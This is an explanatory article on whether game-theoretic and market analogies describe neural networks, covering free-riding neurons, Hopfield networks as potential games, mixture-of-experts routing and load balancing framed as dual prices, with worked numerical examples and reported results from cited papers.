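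An observer cannot tell from the outputs alone which kind of training took place, and so cannot call the low output free-riding without knowing what the designer trained the units on. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* gives a test for whether separate losses are equivalent to a single shared function. For two units, the rate at which b changes a's gradient must equal the rate at which a changes b's gradient. In the free-riding game both rates are 1, so it too is a potential game, with the common function ½(1 − a − b)² + a² + b². A designer who trained both units jointly on that function would also get an output of 1/4 from each.

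Some writers assign the payoffs without checking them against the training rule. Zaitseva, Tomilov and Gusarova (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training*, argue that neurons free-ride under ordinary *backpropagation*, which computes gradients layer by layer. In their game, a neuron can learn a reusable feature, such as redness, or a shortcut, such as "red car". A neuron that learns the reusable feature bears the whole cost, but all the neurons in the layer share the benefit equally. With 150 neurons, a benefit of 30 and a cost of 1, each neuron's share is only 0.2, so every neuron takes the shortcut, even though each reusable feature would add 29 to the layer's total payoff.

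But backpropagation gives each neuron the gradient of the whole loss, without dividing the benefit by 150. The update rule earlier in Zaitseva and colleagues' paper does the same. Networks do learn shortcuts, but the simpler explanation is that shortcuts lower the training loss. The paper's remedy, which randomly blocks some neurons' gradients, made networks more robust to noise on some datasets and less robust on others, so the experiments do not establish that the game describes training.

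*Potential Games for Self-Neighborhood Channel Mixing in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats this gap more carefully. It models the nodes of a graph as players with payoffs, but warns that training may not reach an equilibrium because a single trained policy sets all their actions. It then freezes the trained network and measures how much each node could gain by changing only its own action. Any claim that a network's parts are in equilibrium should include a similar check.

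### A large gradient is not a reward

The size of a component's gradient should not be treated as its payoff, because the gradient can shrink as the loss falls. In the two-unit example, if both outputs start at 0, each unit's gradient under joint training is −2 and the loss is 1. With a step size of 0.1, both outputs rise to 0.2, the gradients shrink to −0.8 and the loss falls to 0.44. At the optimum, the gradients are zero. If larger gradients meant larger payoffs, the units would therefore do best by keeping their outputs as far from the optimum as possible.

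A large update can also shrink a component's output. If both outputs start at 1, the gradients are 4, twice as large as in the first case, and the same step size cuts each output to 0.6.

The size of a unit's gradient depends largely on factors outside the unit. In Balduzzi's regression problem, the later layers multiplied the unit's output by 2. If they multiplied it by 4 instead, the unit's gradient would be twice as large for the same error at the end of the network. Frequent updates may also make a component more useful and so lead to more updates later. This feedback in training would occur whether or not the component had anything to gain.

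### Neurons trained to attract weight

Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training*, give neurons a private payoff. Each neuron controls its incoming weights, and its payoff is the length of its vector of outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), which the next layer's neurons control. The paper calls this length "attention", which is unrelated to attention heads. Only the neurons in the last layer minimise the loss. Each neuron can move its weights only a limited distance in one step.

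The resulting training method, BackMAN, is close to backpropagation. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 3 and 4, so its utility is 5. Each neuron in the next layer has a signal that shows whether its summed input should rise or fall, and it changes each incoming weight by this signal times the output it receives through that weight. If the two signals are 0.1 and −0.05 and the first neuron's output is y, its outgoing weights change by 0.1y and −0.05y. Its utility rises by about (3 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.05)y / 5, or 0.02y, so a higher y increases its utility more. The sum in the brackets, 0.1, is also the signal backpropagation would send to this neuron to lower the loss.

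The two methods differ in scaling. BackMAN rescales each neuron's signal so that its step is as long as permitted. For a single training example and equal limits, this makes the two signals equal in size, say 0.1 and −0.1. The sum is now 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the neuron gains by *lowering* its output, although raising it would lower the loss. This case helps answer the third question, whether a component changes in response to its own gain.

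Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that as the step limit shrinks towards zero, each neuron's best response approaches the BackMAN update. The proof assumes piecewise-linear activation functions and neurons that look only one step ahead. They also prove that BackMAN becomes ordinary gradient descent if every scaling factor is 1. However, making every factor 1 generally requires a different step limit for each neuron, and their main best-response theorem gives all neurons the same limit. The two theorems together therefore do not show that self-interested neurons would choose ordinary gradient descent.

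Their image-classification tests compared the two methods on identical networks.

| Dataset and network | Backpropagation | BackMAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.10% | 98.93% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 71.24% | 66.27% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8% | 91.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.61% | 63.00% |

BackMAN forgot less than backpropagation when learning five tasks involving digits one after another. Its final average accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 73.5% for backpropagation, although it did worse on the last task (86.7% versus 93.4%). It also did better in fully connected networks with more than six hidden layers. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues suggest that the rescaling may act like normalisation, a common technique that keeps signals at a steady size. If so, the advantage comes from the arithmetic of the update, and a designer could add the same rescaling without giving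 neurons a payoff.

### Games in which only activity changes

Other theorists apply game theory to a network with fixed weights, treating each neuron's or layer's output as its move. These games describe how the network's activity settles, which is a different process from training.

In a Hopfield network, for instance, each neuron is either +1 or −1 and switches to match the sign of its total input. *Neural networks and games* (Neary, 2026) proves that when connections are equally strong in both directions, these networks are equivalent to a class of two-action potential games. The network's stored patterns are Nash equilibria. Each neuron has its own payoff, but as in the free-riding example, a single function rises whenever any neuron increases its own payoff by switching.

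That function need not favour the outcome with the highest total payoff. In Neary's four-neuron example, a designer stores two patterns, one with every neuron at +1 and one with every neuron at −1. A third, unintended equilibrium has two neurons at each value. Its potential is higher than that of the intended patterns (1 against 0.75), but its total payoff under Neary's formula is lower (1.25 against 1.5). Neary says the equivalence translates a known result into another language, which does not make it new, but he hopes it will prompt new questions.

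Biological circuits lack this symmetry, because excitatory neurons only raise the activity of others and inhibitory neurons only lower it. *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single function with a separate energy for each neuron. Moving downhill on these energies reproduces the standard equations for the neurons' activity, so the game reinterprets the circuit's behaviour without changing it.

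The interpretation of neurons as selfish agents works only in part. Betteti and colleagues study one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and vary how strongly the excitatory population stimulates itself. Activity always settles at a unique Nash equilibrium when this strength is below 1, and cycles indefinitely when it is just above 2.5, with the other settings they chose. In between, activity can spiral into a steady state that is not a Nash equilibrium. The excitatory population is then at the top of its own energy curve, so a move in either direction would lower its energy. A self-interested player would move, but the equations correctly predict that the population stays, because the slope at the top is zero and inhibition pulls its activity back if it drifts.

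Djehiche and Tembine (2024), in *The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria*, treat whole layers as the players. They feed a network's output back in as its input until the values stop changing, and they rewrite each activation function as the solution to a small minimisation problem. The rectifier, for example, returns the non-negative number closest to its input. Each layer's output then minimises its own objective, and a point where the values stop changing is a Nash equilibrium. They prove that with three or more layers, some of these games have no potential function.

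The title claims more than the theorem proves. The proof does not depend on training, so it also applies to random weights, provided the repeated process has a point where it can stop. The rewriting also requires an activation function that never decreases. GELU decreases slightly over some negative inputs, so the proof does not cover it, although it is common in transformers and is one of the 40 functions that Djehiche and Tembine list. Their separate theorem about training gives every layer its own target outputs, whereas ordinary training supplies targets only for the last layer.

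## Expert routing: whose scores decide, and whether experts compete

The routing step in a mixture-of-experts layer is the part of a language model that looks most like an auction. Every expert has a score for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. Whether the experts are bidding depends on where the scores come from and how training affects them.

### From router scores to the layer's output

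Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and runs two of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by its own matrix and produces scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. In the version described in *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025), the layer then works as follows:

1. A softmax turns the four scores into shares of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.
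2. The layer keeps the two highest shares, A's and B's, and skips C and D.
3. It divides each remaining share by their total, which gives A a weight of 0.73 and B a weight of 0.27.
4. A and B process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs using these weights. If A outputs (2, 0) and B outputs (0, 4), the result is (1.46, 1.08).

Some models leave out the third step, and some replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score independently of the others. But picking the top k scores is the de facto standard in modern language models, according to *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025).

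The router's matrix holds one list of numbers for each expert, and an expert's score is the dot product of that list and the token's vector. The experts' own matrices play no part in the scores, as if an auctioneer filled in all the bids from his own notes about the bidders.

Training never rewards an expert's list for winning tokens as such, even if we treat the list as part of the expert. We could treat it that way because each module in Chang and colleagues' society similarly has its own bidding network. But gradient descent raises an expert's score if shifting the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the shared loss. In the example, suppose the loss falls when the first number in the output rises. A's output has a 2 there and the blend has 1.46, so A's score goes up and B's goes down.

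The adjustment also depends on comparing experts. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained over 2,000 models and found that models that ran only one expert per token did worse than the general trend at equal compute. They suggest this is because each token's gradient reaches only one expert's list, so training cannot calibrate the lists against each other.

### Tokens choosing experts, or experts choosing tokens

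The design above is called *token choice*, because the layer picks the best experts for each token. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022) reversed this in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*. Their design, *expert choice*, has the layer pick the best tokens for each expert, and every expert takes the same number. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as "who selects whom".

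The same table of shares can serve both designs. Here are three tokens and three experts:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Token 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Token 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If each token goes to its best expert, the layer compares scores within each row, and A gets all three tokens while B and C get none. If each expert takes its best token, the layer compares scores within each column. A and C both take token 2, B takes token 1, and no expert takes token 3, so it passes through the layer unchanged. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) notes that under expert choice, it is common for tokens to be picked by more than one expert or by none.

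In market terms, experts compete for tokens in token choice, while tokens compete for places at experts in Zhou and colleagues' expert choice. Both designs compute the scores with a single learned matrix and a softmax over experts. They differ only in whether the scores are used to rank experts for each token or tokens for each expert. The same scores can be read as the experts' bids or the tokens' bids, so they don't determine which of the two is the bidder.

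Performance depends on whether tokens choose experts or experts choose tokens. Under token choice, Zhou and colleagues observed that some experts received 20% to 40% more tokens than they had room for, and the layer dropped the excess. Expert choice reached the same accuracy at predicting text as a standard design with two experts per token, in less than half as many training steps. Each step was also faster because no overloaded expert held up the rest. On 11 language tasks, their largest expert-choice model averaged 92.6, compared with 90.3 for two-expert token choice and 88.9 for one-expert token choice. They attribute these results to balanced loads and flexible use of computation, an explanation that requires no assumption about what experts gain.

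With expert choice, whether an expert takes a token depends on the other tokens in the batch, including later ones in the same text, which a model that generates one token at a time doesn't have yet. This is less of a problem for diffusion language models, which work on many positions at once.

### How the loss makes experts cooperate or compete

The original paper on mixtures of experts gives a precise account of when experts compete. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), used a *gating network*, an early form of router, to give each expert a share p of the responsibility for each training case. All the experts processed every case. The paper compares three ways of measuring the error:

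- *Blended error*: combine the experts' outputs using their shares, then take the squared distance between the blend and the target.
- *Average separate error*: take the squared distance between each expert's output and the target, then average these distances using the shares.
- *Mixture likelihood*: treat each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve, and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole mixture gives to the target. For target d and outputs o, this is −log Σ p·exp(−½(d − o)²).

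Suppose the target is 3, one expert outputs 2, another outputs 5, and each has a share of 0.5. The blend is 3.5, which is too high. The table shows the gradient for each expert's output, and training moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient.

| Error measure | Expert with output 2 | Expert with output 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blended error | +0.5, so the output falls | +0.5, so the output falls |
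| Average separate error | −1, so the output rises | +2, so the output falls |
| Mixture likelihood | −0.82, so the output rises | +0.36, so the output falls |

With the blended error, training pushes the first expert's output below 2, away from the target, because the other expert's output is too high. The same objection to averaging appears in lecture notes from the University of Toronto, which explain that each model compensates for the combined error of the others. Jacobs and colleagues say this coupling makes experts "cooperate nicely" but tends to involve many experts in every case.

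With the average separate error, each expert has to produce the whole answer, so both outputs move towards 3, but the worse expert's output moves twice as fast. The mixture likelihood corrects this by weighting each expert's gradient by how well that expert fits the case compared with the others. The better expert's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so its output now moves faster than the worse expert's. The expert that fits best therefore learns the most from the case, which is what Jacobs and colleagues mean by competition.

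All three measures are shared losses. Jacobs and colleagues made the experts compete instead of cooperate by changing one formula, without giving any expert a private payoff. We can also use the formula to predict which experts will change and by how much, but we could not work out which of the three rows to expect from calling the experts bidders.

In a test on telling apart four vowels spoken by 75 people, mixtures of four or eight very simple experts trained with the mixture likelihood needed about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for single networks. All the systems reached the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise solution. Then small differences in the errors the experts received grew, and different experts came to handle different pairs of vowels.

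Current language models use the blended form. Li and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which the layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs and training minimises one cross-entropy loss on the model's predictions, plus a term for balancing the experts' loads. All the experts chosen for a token therefore get a gradient in the same direction. In the example with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, A gets 73% of the layer's gradient and B gets 27%. They cooperate on the output and compete only to be chosen, since the layer runs two of its four experts for each token. If the layer runs just one expert per token, that expert has no partner to compensate for, but its output is still added to those of the other layers.

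### How a few experts end up with most of the tokens

Without intervention, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) calls this "collapse", and *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024) calls it "expert starvation".

Nowlan and Hinton's *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* describes two effects of gradient descent that reinforce each other. Gradient descent raises the share given to each expert that does better than average on a case, and it improves each expert most on the cases where its share is already high. This cycle can be more severe in modern layers that send each token only to the top k experts, because the other experts get no gradient from that token.

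A slight difference in scores is enough to start the cycle. In a simple example, two experts start with an error of 1 on every token, and the first has a slightly higher score. Each token that an expert processes reduces its error by 10%. If the layer always runs the higher-scoring expert, after ten tokens the first expert's error is about 0.35 and the second's is still 1. Training has made the first expert the better choice, although the two were equally good at the start.

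This happens without either expert wanting tokens, and the bidder model makes a worse prediction here than the arithmetic does. A bidder that gained from receiving tokens would raise its bid after losing repeatedly. An expert that receives no tokens can't respond this way, because its parameters get no gradient from the prediction loss. Designers have to bring it back into use, for example by adding a balancing term to the loss or a bias to the expert's score.

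The same process can be useful or wasteful. In every simulation by Jacobs and colleagues, all but two or three experts ended with a share of practically zero, but those remaining were enough for four vowels. With ten vowels, Nowlan and Hinton found that the final mixture often effectively used less than half of its original parameters. They think this pruning partly explains why the mixtures did so well on new speakers, with 15.1% errors against 23.3% for a single network when both used only the basic sound frequencies. In a large language model, though, idle experts take up memory and contribute nothing.

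### Experts that compute their own scores

Some recent designs remove the router. In *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) object that a router has to predict which expert will do well without direct information about the experts. They propose scoring each expert by the size of its own internal activity.

Lv and colleagues first tried this on models that had already been trained. They removed the routers, had every expert start processing every token, and continued only with the experts whose internal vectors were longest. Mixtral 8×7B scored 66.7% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 70.4% with its routers. Phi-3.5-MoE fell from 78.2% to 38.0%, where guessing would give 25%. These are the best scores from measuring vector length at five different places, and the best place varied between models and tests. Lv and colleagues conclude that experts "know" what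 they can handle, but the Phi result makes this doubtful for models trained with routers.

They then trained models with the new rule from the start. Each expert multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix of its own, and the length of the result is its score. If one expert gets (3, 4) and another gets (1, 2), their scores are 5 and about 2.2. The layer continues with the highest-scoring experts and weights their outputs with a softmax, as before. In models with 732 million parameters, eight versions of this design averaged between 43.8% and 44.5% on eight tasks, all slightly above the 43.7% average of the best version with a router. The new design ran at up to 97% of the usual speed and used more memory.

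Lv and colleagues considered whether some experts might become "egoistic" and produce large activations on every token. An expert could easily do this by doubling every number in its small matrix and halving every number in the matrix that follows. Its score would double while its output stayed the same, and it would get the extra tokens without any penalty. An expert trained to win tokens should learn to do something like this.

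The average activation sizes of experts in the same layer were similar for almost all of training, even without a balancing term. Some experts had much smaller activations early on, but the gap closed by itself. This is evidence against inflated scores among a few experts, but it would not reveal equal inflation across all of them. The stronger reason to doubt equal inflation is that training adjusts the small matrices to lower the shared loss, and an expert receiving more tokens doesn't lower that loss unless it handles them well.

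*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also removes the comparison between experts. Each expert's score is the length of its internal vector minus its own learned threshold, or 0 if the difference is negative. The expert runs if its score is at least as large as a model-wide cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, an expert with length 5 and threshold 3.5 scores 1.5 and runs, while an expert with length 4 and threshold 4.2 scores 0 and doesn't. Raising one expert's score no longer stops another from running, so several experts can run for one token and none for the next.

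They measured *perplexity*, which is e to the power of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Approximate size | Standard router | Routing-free |
|---|---|---|
| 95 million parameters | 31.22 | 28.33 |
| 300 million parameters | 25.00 | 22.08 |
| 800 million parameters | 24.58 | 19.97 |

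The average score on nine benchmarks improved by less, from 40.0% to 40.8% for the largest models. The standard model gained surprisingly little when its size nearly tripled from 290 million parameters, so part of the gap in the last row may come from a weak baseline. All the models trained for one pass over a single dataset.

At the smallest size, Liu and colleagues also tested the changes separately. Replacing the router with self-computed scores, as Lv and colleagues did, lowered perplexity from 31.22 to 30.00. Keeping the router but removing both the softmax and the top-k choice lowered it to 29.60. In this test, removing competition between experts helped slightly more than letting them compute their own scores.

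The number of experts that run must still be limited, because running all of them would defeat the purpose of the design. Liu and colleagues add a balancing term to the loss and strengthen it whenever more experts run than a set target. Applying the target to the whole model lets one layer run more experts if others run fewer. This gave a perplexity of 28.74, far better than the 39.44 from applying the target to each layer.

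A self-computed score is closer to a bid in that the expert's own parameters determine it, so the expert more clearly controls it. But the expert still makes no payment, and training still changes its parameters to lower the shared loss, whereas each of Chang and colleagues' modules learned to raise its own utility.

### Experts as specialists

The market picture also suggests that each expert specializes in an area, such as medicine or computer code, and attracts tokens from that area. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32 experts per token, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64.

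They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a very large set. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had a single niche, its 20 features should all fall into one group. Features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE-1B-7B, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many subjects.

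One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b handles words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Lasy and colleagues also sorted about 10 million tokens by source, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. Most experts received tokens from each source at or below that source's rate in the whole collection.

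They offer two explanations. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much, as in superposition, so it makes sense for one expert to handle both bruises and diodes. And if training balances the experts' loads over small batches, which may contain only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts. Neither explanation involves experts competing for inputs. A defender of the market picture could compare the expert to a conglomerate, but that would explain the result after the fact rather than predict it.

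A single feature can also be involved in choosing several experts. Every token in gpt-oss-20b goes to four experts, so all four receive any feature active on that token. The same feature can be active on tokens sent to other experts. Lasy and colleagues do not measure how many experts a typical feature supports, because their method assigns each feature to at most one expert. They do show that features jointly determine the routing. In one layer, predictions of the router's choices scored 0.28 when they used one active feature per token and 0.79 when they used 128, where 1 is perfect.

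Their plain-language descriptions of experts are more accurate than earlier ones but far from complete. On the same scale, they scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most common tokens.

Other studies seem to support the idea of specialists. Lasy and colleagues cite findings that removing half of a model's experts preserved most of its ability to write code, and that switching off a few experts changed whether a model refused requests. They reply that these results show that an expert takes part in a task but don't rule out that it does other things too. *Conditional computation in neural networks* mentions a system that assigned experts at random and did surprisingly well, which suggests that matching tokens to experts can matter less than the market analogy implies.

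Niches can still be useful when the subjects are sharply separated. Falke and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts and reserved four of the 32 experts for each language. When they sent every token to its own language's experts, the model did worse than with a learned router. When they did this only for the half of the tokens whose language was easiest to identify, and let the router place the rest, the model did better than with any learned router they tried. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages, and restricting them to one group of experts offered little benefit.

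## Load balancing as a price on busy experts

Engineers stop a few experts from receiving most of the tokens by making busy experts less likely to be chosen. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, does this with one adjustable number per expert. The number is a price in the precise sense used in mathematical optimisation, which doesn't involve bidding.

### The best balanced assignment

Suppose a layer has E experts and runs K of them for each of the T tokens in a batch. The layer then makes KT assignments, so equal loads would give each expert L = KT/E tokens. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, describe the ideal as an *assignment problem*, where the goal is to maximize the total score of the assignments while giving every token exactly K experts and every expert exactly L tokens.

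Here are four tokens and two experts, with one expert per token, so L is 2:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Without the load limit, all four tokens go to A and the total is 3.0. To balance the loads, two tokens have to move to B, and each move lowers the total by that token's lead. Tokens 3 and 4 have the smallest leads, 0.3 and 0.1, so moving them gives the best balanced total, 2.6. Moving tokens 1 and 2 instead would give 1.8.

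Putting a price on expert A gives the same assignment without comparing the tokens with each other. Subtracting a price of 0.4 from A's scores lowers them to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If each token then goes to the expert with the higher score, tokens 1 and 2 stay with A, and tokens 3 and 4 go to B. Any price between 0.3 and 0.5 has this result.

The ends of that range are the values of gaining and losing a place at A. The best total would rise by 0.3, to 2.9, if A took three tokens and B took one, and would fall by 0.5, to 2.1, if A took one and B took three. The *shadow price* of a limit is the amount the objective would gain from one more unit of the limited resource. Because tokens can't be split, gaining a place and losing one have different values here, and any price between the two works.

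The general argument uses a second problem, called the *dual*. For any set of prices, calculate:

bound = each token's K highest scores after subtracting prices, added over all tokens, + L × the sum of the prices

Every balanced assignment puts exactly L tokens on each expert, so the prices subtract the same amount from every balanced total, and the last term adds that amount back. Giving each token its highest scores after subtracting prices yields at least as high a total as any balanced assignment, so the bound is never lower than the best balanced total. With prices of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on A and none on B, the bound is 3.0, 2.7, 2.6 and 2.7, respectively.

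The dual problem is to find the prices that make the bound as low as possible. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lowest bound equals the best balanced total, provided KT divides evenly among the experts, so prices that support the best balanced assignment always exist in that case. Usually only one assignment is best, but a range of prices supports it, as in the example.

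### DeepSeek's rule

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each expert a *bias*, which starts at 0. For each training batch:

1. The layer adds each expert's bias to its score for every token and picks the K experts with the highest sums.
2. It weights the chosen experts' outputs by their original scores, without the biases.
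3. The training program updates the network's parameters and treats the biases as constants.
4. It counts the tokens that each expert received. It lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a fixed step, such as 0.001, and raises the bias of every underloaded expert by the same step.

A positive bias makes an expert easier to choose, so it acts as a subsidy. The price is the bias with its sign reversed. If the four tokens above appear in every batch and the step is 0.1, the rule works as follows:

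| Batch | Bias of A | Bias of B | Gap | Tokens sent to A | Tokens sent to B | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 3.0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2.6 |

The loads are now equal, so the biases stop changing. Only the difference between the biases affects routing, so charging 0.4 for A, subsidising B by 0.4, or doing half of each sends the tokens to the same places.

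Wang and colleagues compared the rule with an *auxiliary loss*, the usual balancing term in the loss. In models with 1 billion parameters, the rule lowered perplexity slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50, and balanced the loads much better. The busiest expert in a layer received on average 4% more tokens than its fair share, compared with 72% more under the auxiliary loss. Models with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. Unlike expert choice, the rule doesn't depend on later tokens, because it sets the biases from the loads in previous batches.

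DeepSeek combined the rule with another balancing method to train DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4. Li points out that V3 used a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar combination. In V4's first few layers, a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts, so those layers have no learned preferences for a price to offset.

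### What the theory guarantees

Han and Zhong show that DeepSeek's rule is a *primal-dual method*, which alternates between the assignment problem and its dual. The assignment step sends each token to the K experts with the highest biased scores. The price step changes each expert's bias in proportion to L minus its load, which moves the biases in a direction that lowers the bound. In the example, a small price on A lowers four scores by that amount and adds it back twice, so the bound falls by twice the price. This multiple of two equals the number of extra tokens at A. DeepSeek's version uses only the sign of L minus the load and changes each bias by a fixed amount.

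The rule adjusts the prices once per batch. An ordinary optimiser would repeat the two steps until the prices settled, but that would be slow in a language model because each layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start.

Han and Zhong first assume that scores never change or tie. A token then switches only to an expert in a less loaded category, for example from an overloaded expert to a balanced or underloaded one. If the step is small enough, every expert's load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of L and stays there. In their experiments, L was about 24,600 tokens and E − 1 was 63, so the error would be at most about 0.3%.

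However, the theorem requires a very small step, less than half the smallest difference between two tokens' leads, for every pair of experts. In the four-token example the leads are 0.2 apart, so the step must be below 0.1, and the guarantee doesn't cover the step of 0.1 even though it works. The experiments had about 262,000 tokens per batch, and all the leads lay between −1 and 1. Some two leads must then differ by less than 0.00001, so the guarantee would need a step below 0.000005. The best step in the experiments was 0.001. At that size many tokens can switch at once, and the theorem doesn't rule out overshooting.

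Their second result allows the scores to vary. It assumes that each expert's scores are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same throughout training, and that the step shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the batch number. It therefore doesn't cover DeepSeek's fixed step. Regret here is the total amount by which the bound exceeds what the best fixed biases would have given. Its expected value grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of batches, so going from a thousand batches to a million slightly less than doubles the limit on regret.

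Han and Zhong also trained 216 models with 1 billion parameters each, using 64 experts per layer and 6 per token. They tried four balancing methods with many settings and reported the run with the lowest validation loss for each method.

| Method | Validation loss | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 3.690 | 0.0744 |
| DeepSeek's fixed step | 3.654 | 0.0893 |
| Step proportional to 1/n | 3.682 | 0.0889 |
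| Step proportional to 1/√n | 3.646 | 0.0896 |

The auxiliary loss balanced the loads best here, although it had done far worse than the biases in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The strength of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues multiplied the auxiliary loss by 0.001, while the best run in Han and Zhong's search used a multiplier of 1. A strong enough penalty can balance the loads, but in both studies the models trained with the auxiliary loss predicted text slightly worse.

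### Other ways to charge a busy expert

An auxiliary loss works like a tax that the router receives through the loss's gradient. The usual formula multiplies each expert's load by its average score, adds the products and scales the sum by a constant. The gradient treats the loads as fixed, so the tax on raising an expert's score is proportional to that expert's load. In the four-token example, A has twice its fair load and B has none. With a constant of 0.01, raising A's average score by 0.1 adds 0.002 to the loss, and raising B's adds nothing.

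Unlike a bias, this tax (the auxiliary loss) changes the router's parameters and can make predictions worse. It is still a term in the shared loss and gives no expert a private payoff. Neitemeier and colleagues show that the auxiliary loss and the bias rule both start from the difference between an expert's load and its fair share. The bias rule uses that difference to adjust a number that affects only which experts are chosen, while the auxiliary loss uses it to adjust the router's scores.

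Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, use duality to derive an auxiliary loss and call each expert's multiplier its "price". In the simplest version, the price is a running average of the share of routing probability that the expert has received, which reduces the noise from single batches. An expert's price can therefore be applied as a penalty in the loss as well as a bias on its scores. The new loss did better than the standard one in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

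In *BASE Layers*, Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) solve the assignment problem for each batch with Dimitri Bertsekas's auction algorithm. The program gives an unplaced token the place with the highest score after subtracting its price, then raises that price until the token's second-best option is about as good. Any token that already held the place returns to the queue. Lewis and colleagues chose this algorithm over an older method because it is easier to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). The procedure has the form of an auction, but the program computes every bid from the table of scores and uses the bids only to solve the assignment problem.

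For the same computing time, their models performed about as well as a standard design with two experts per token and better than one with a single expert. When the trained model is in use, each token goes to its highest-scoring expert without an auction, because a balanced assignment would depend on later tokens, as in expert choice.

*Sinkhorn routing* replaces all-or-nothing assignments with fractions. It starts with a table of positive numbers based on the scores, then alternately rescales the rows so that each token's fractions add up to one and the columns so that all experts have equal totals. The factor that rescales an expert's column acts as a price, since multiplying by a factor is equivalent to adding a bias before taking the exponential. In the four-token example, the leads are spaced evenly around 0.4, so the method gives a price gap of exactly 0.4.

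Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts*, found that training with Sinkhorn routing throughout took 72% longer than training without balancing. They then used it in at most 1% of training steps, which added less than 1% to the training time. Test perplexity was 34.6 to 34.7 with this selective version, 35.0 with an auxiliary loss and 35.3 with Sinkhorn routing throughout. Adding random noise to the scores lowered it to 34.4. They also turn the method off after training. With only one token to route, requiring equal shares would spread the token evenly over all the experts, whatever its scores.

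A newer method calculates the biases directly. 苏剑林 (Jianlin Su, 2026), in *MoE World Tour*, treats balancing as a linear programme. His method, *Quantile Balancing*, sets each expert's bias so that the expert would have received exactly its fair share of the last batch, given the other experts' biases. It doesn't require a step size. In the four-token example, one calculation takes the gap from 0 to 0.5, the top of the working range, where token 2's two scores tie. With many experts, one round doesn't fully solve the problem, because the method calculates each bias from the other experts' old biases, which change at the same time. The developers of Kimi K3 used a version of this method.

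### Congestion prices in PMR

*PMR* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language of prices most openly. Its router compares each token with a set of learned reference patterns, called prototypes, and a separate table scores how well each prototype goes with each expert. After every training step, the program raises the "congestion price" of experts whose share of the tokens was too high and lowers the price of those whose share was too low. It subtracts these prices from the scores in the table. Unlike DeepSeek's biases, the prices therefore affect how much weight each expert's output gets.

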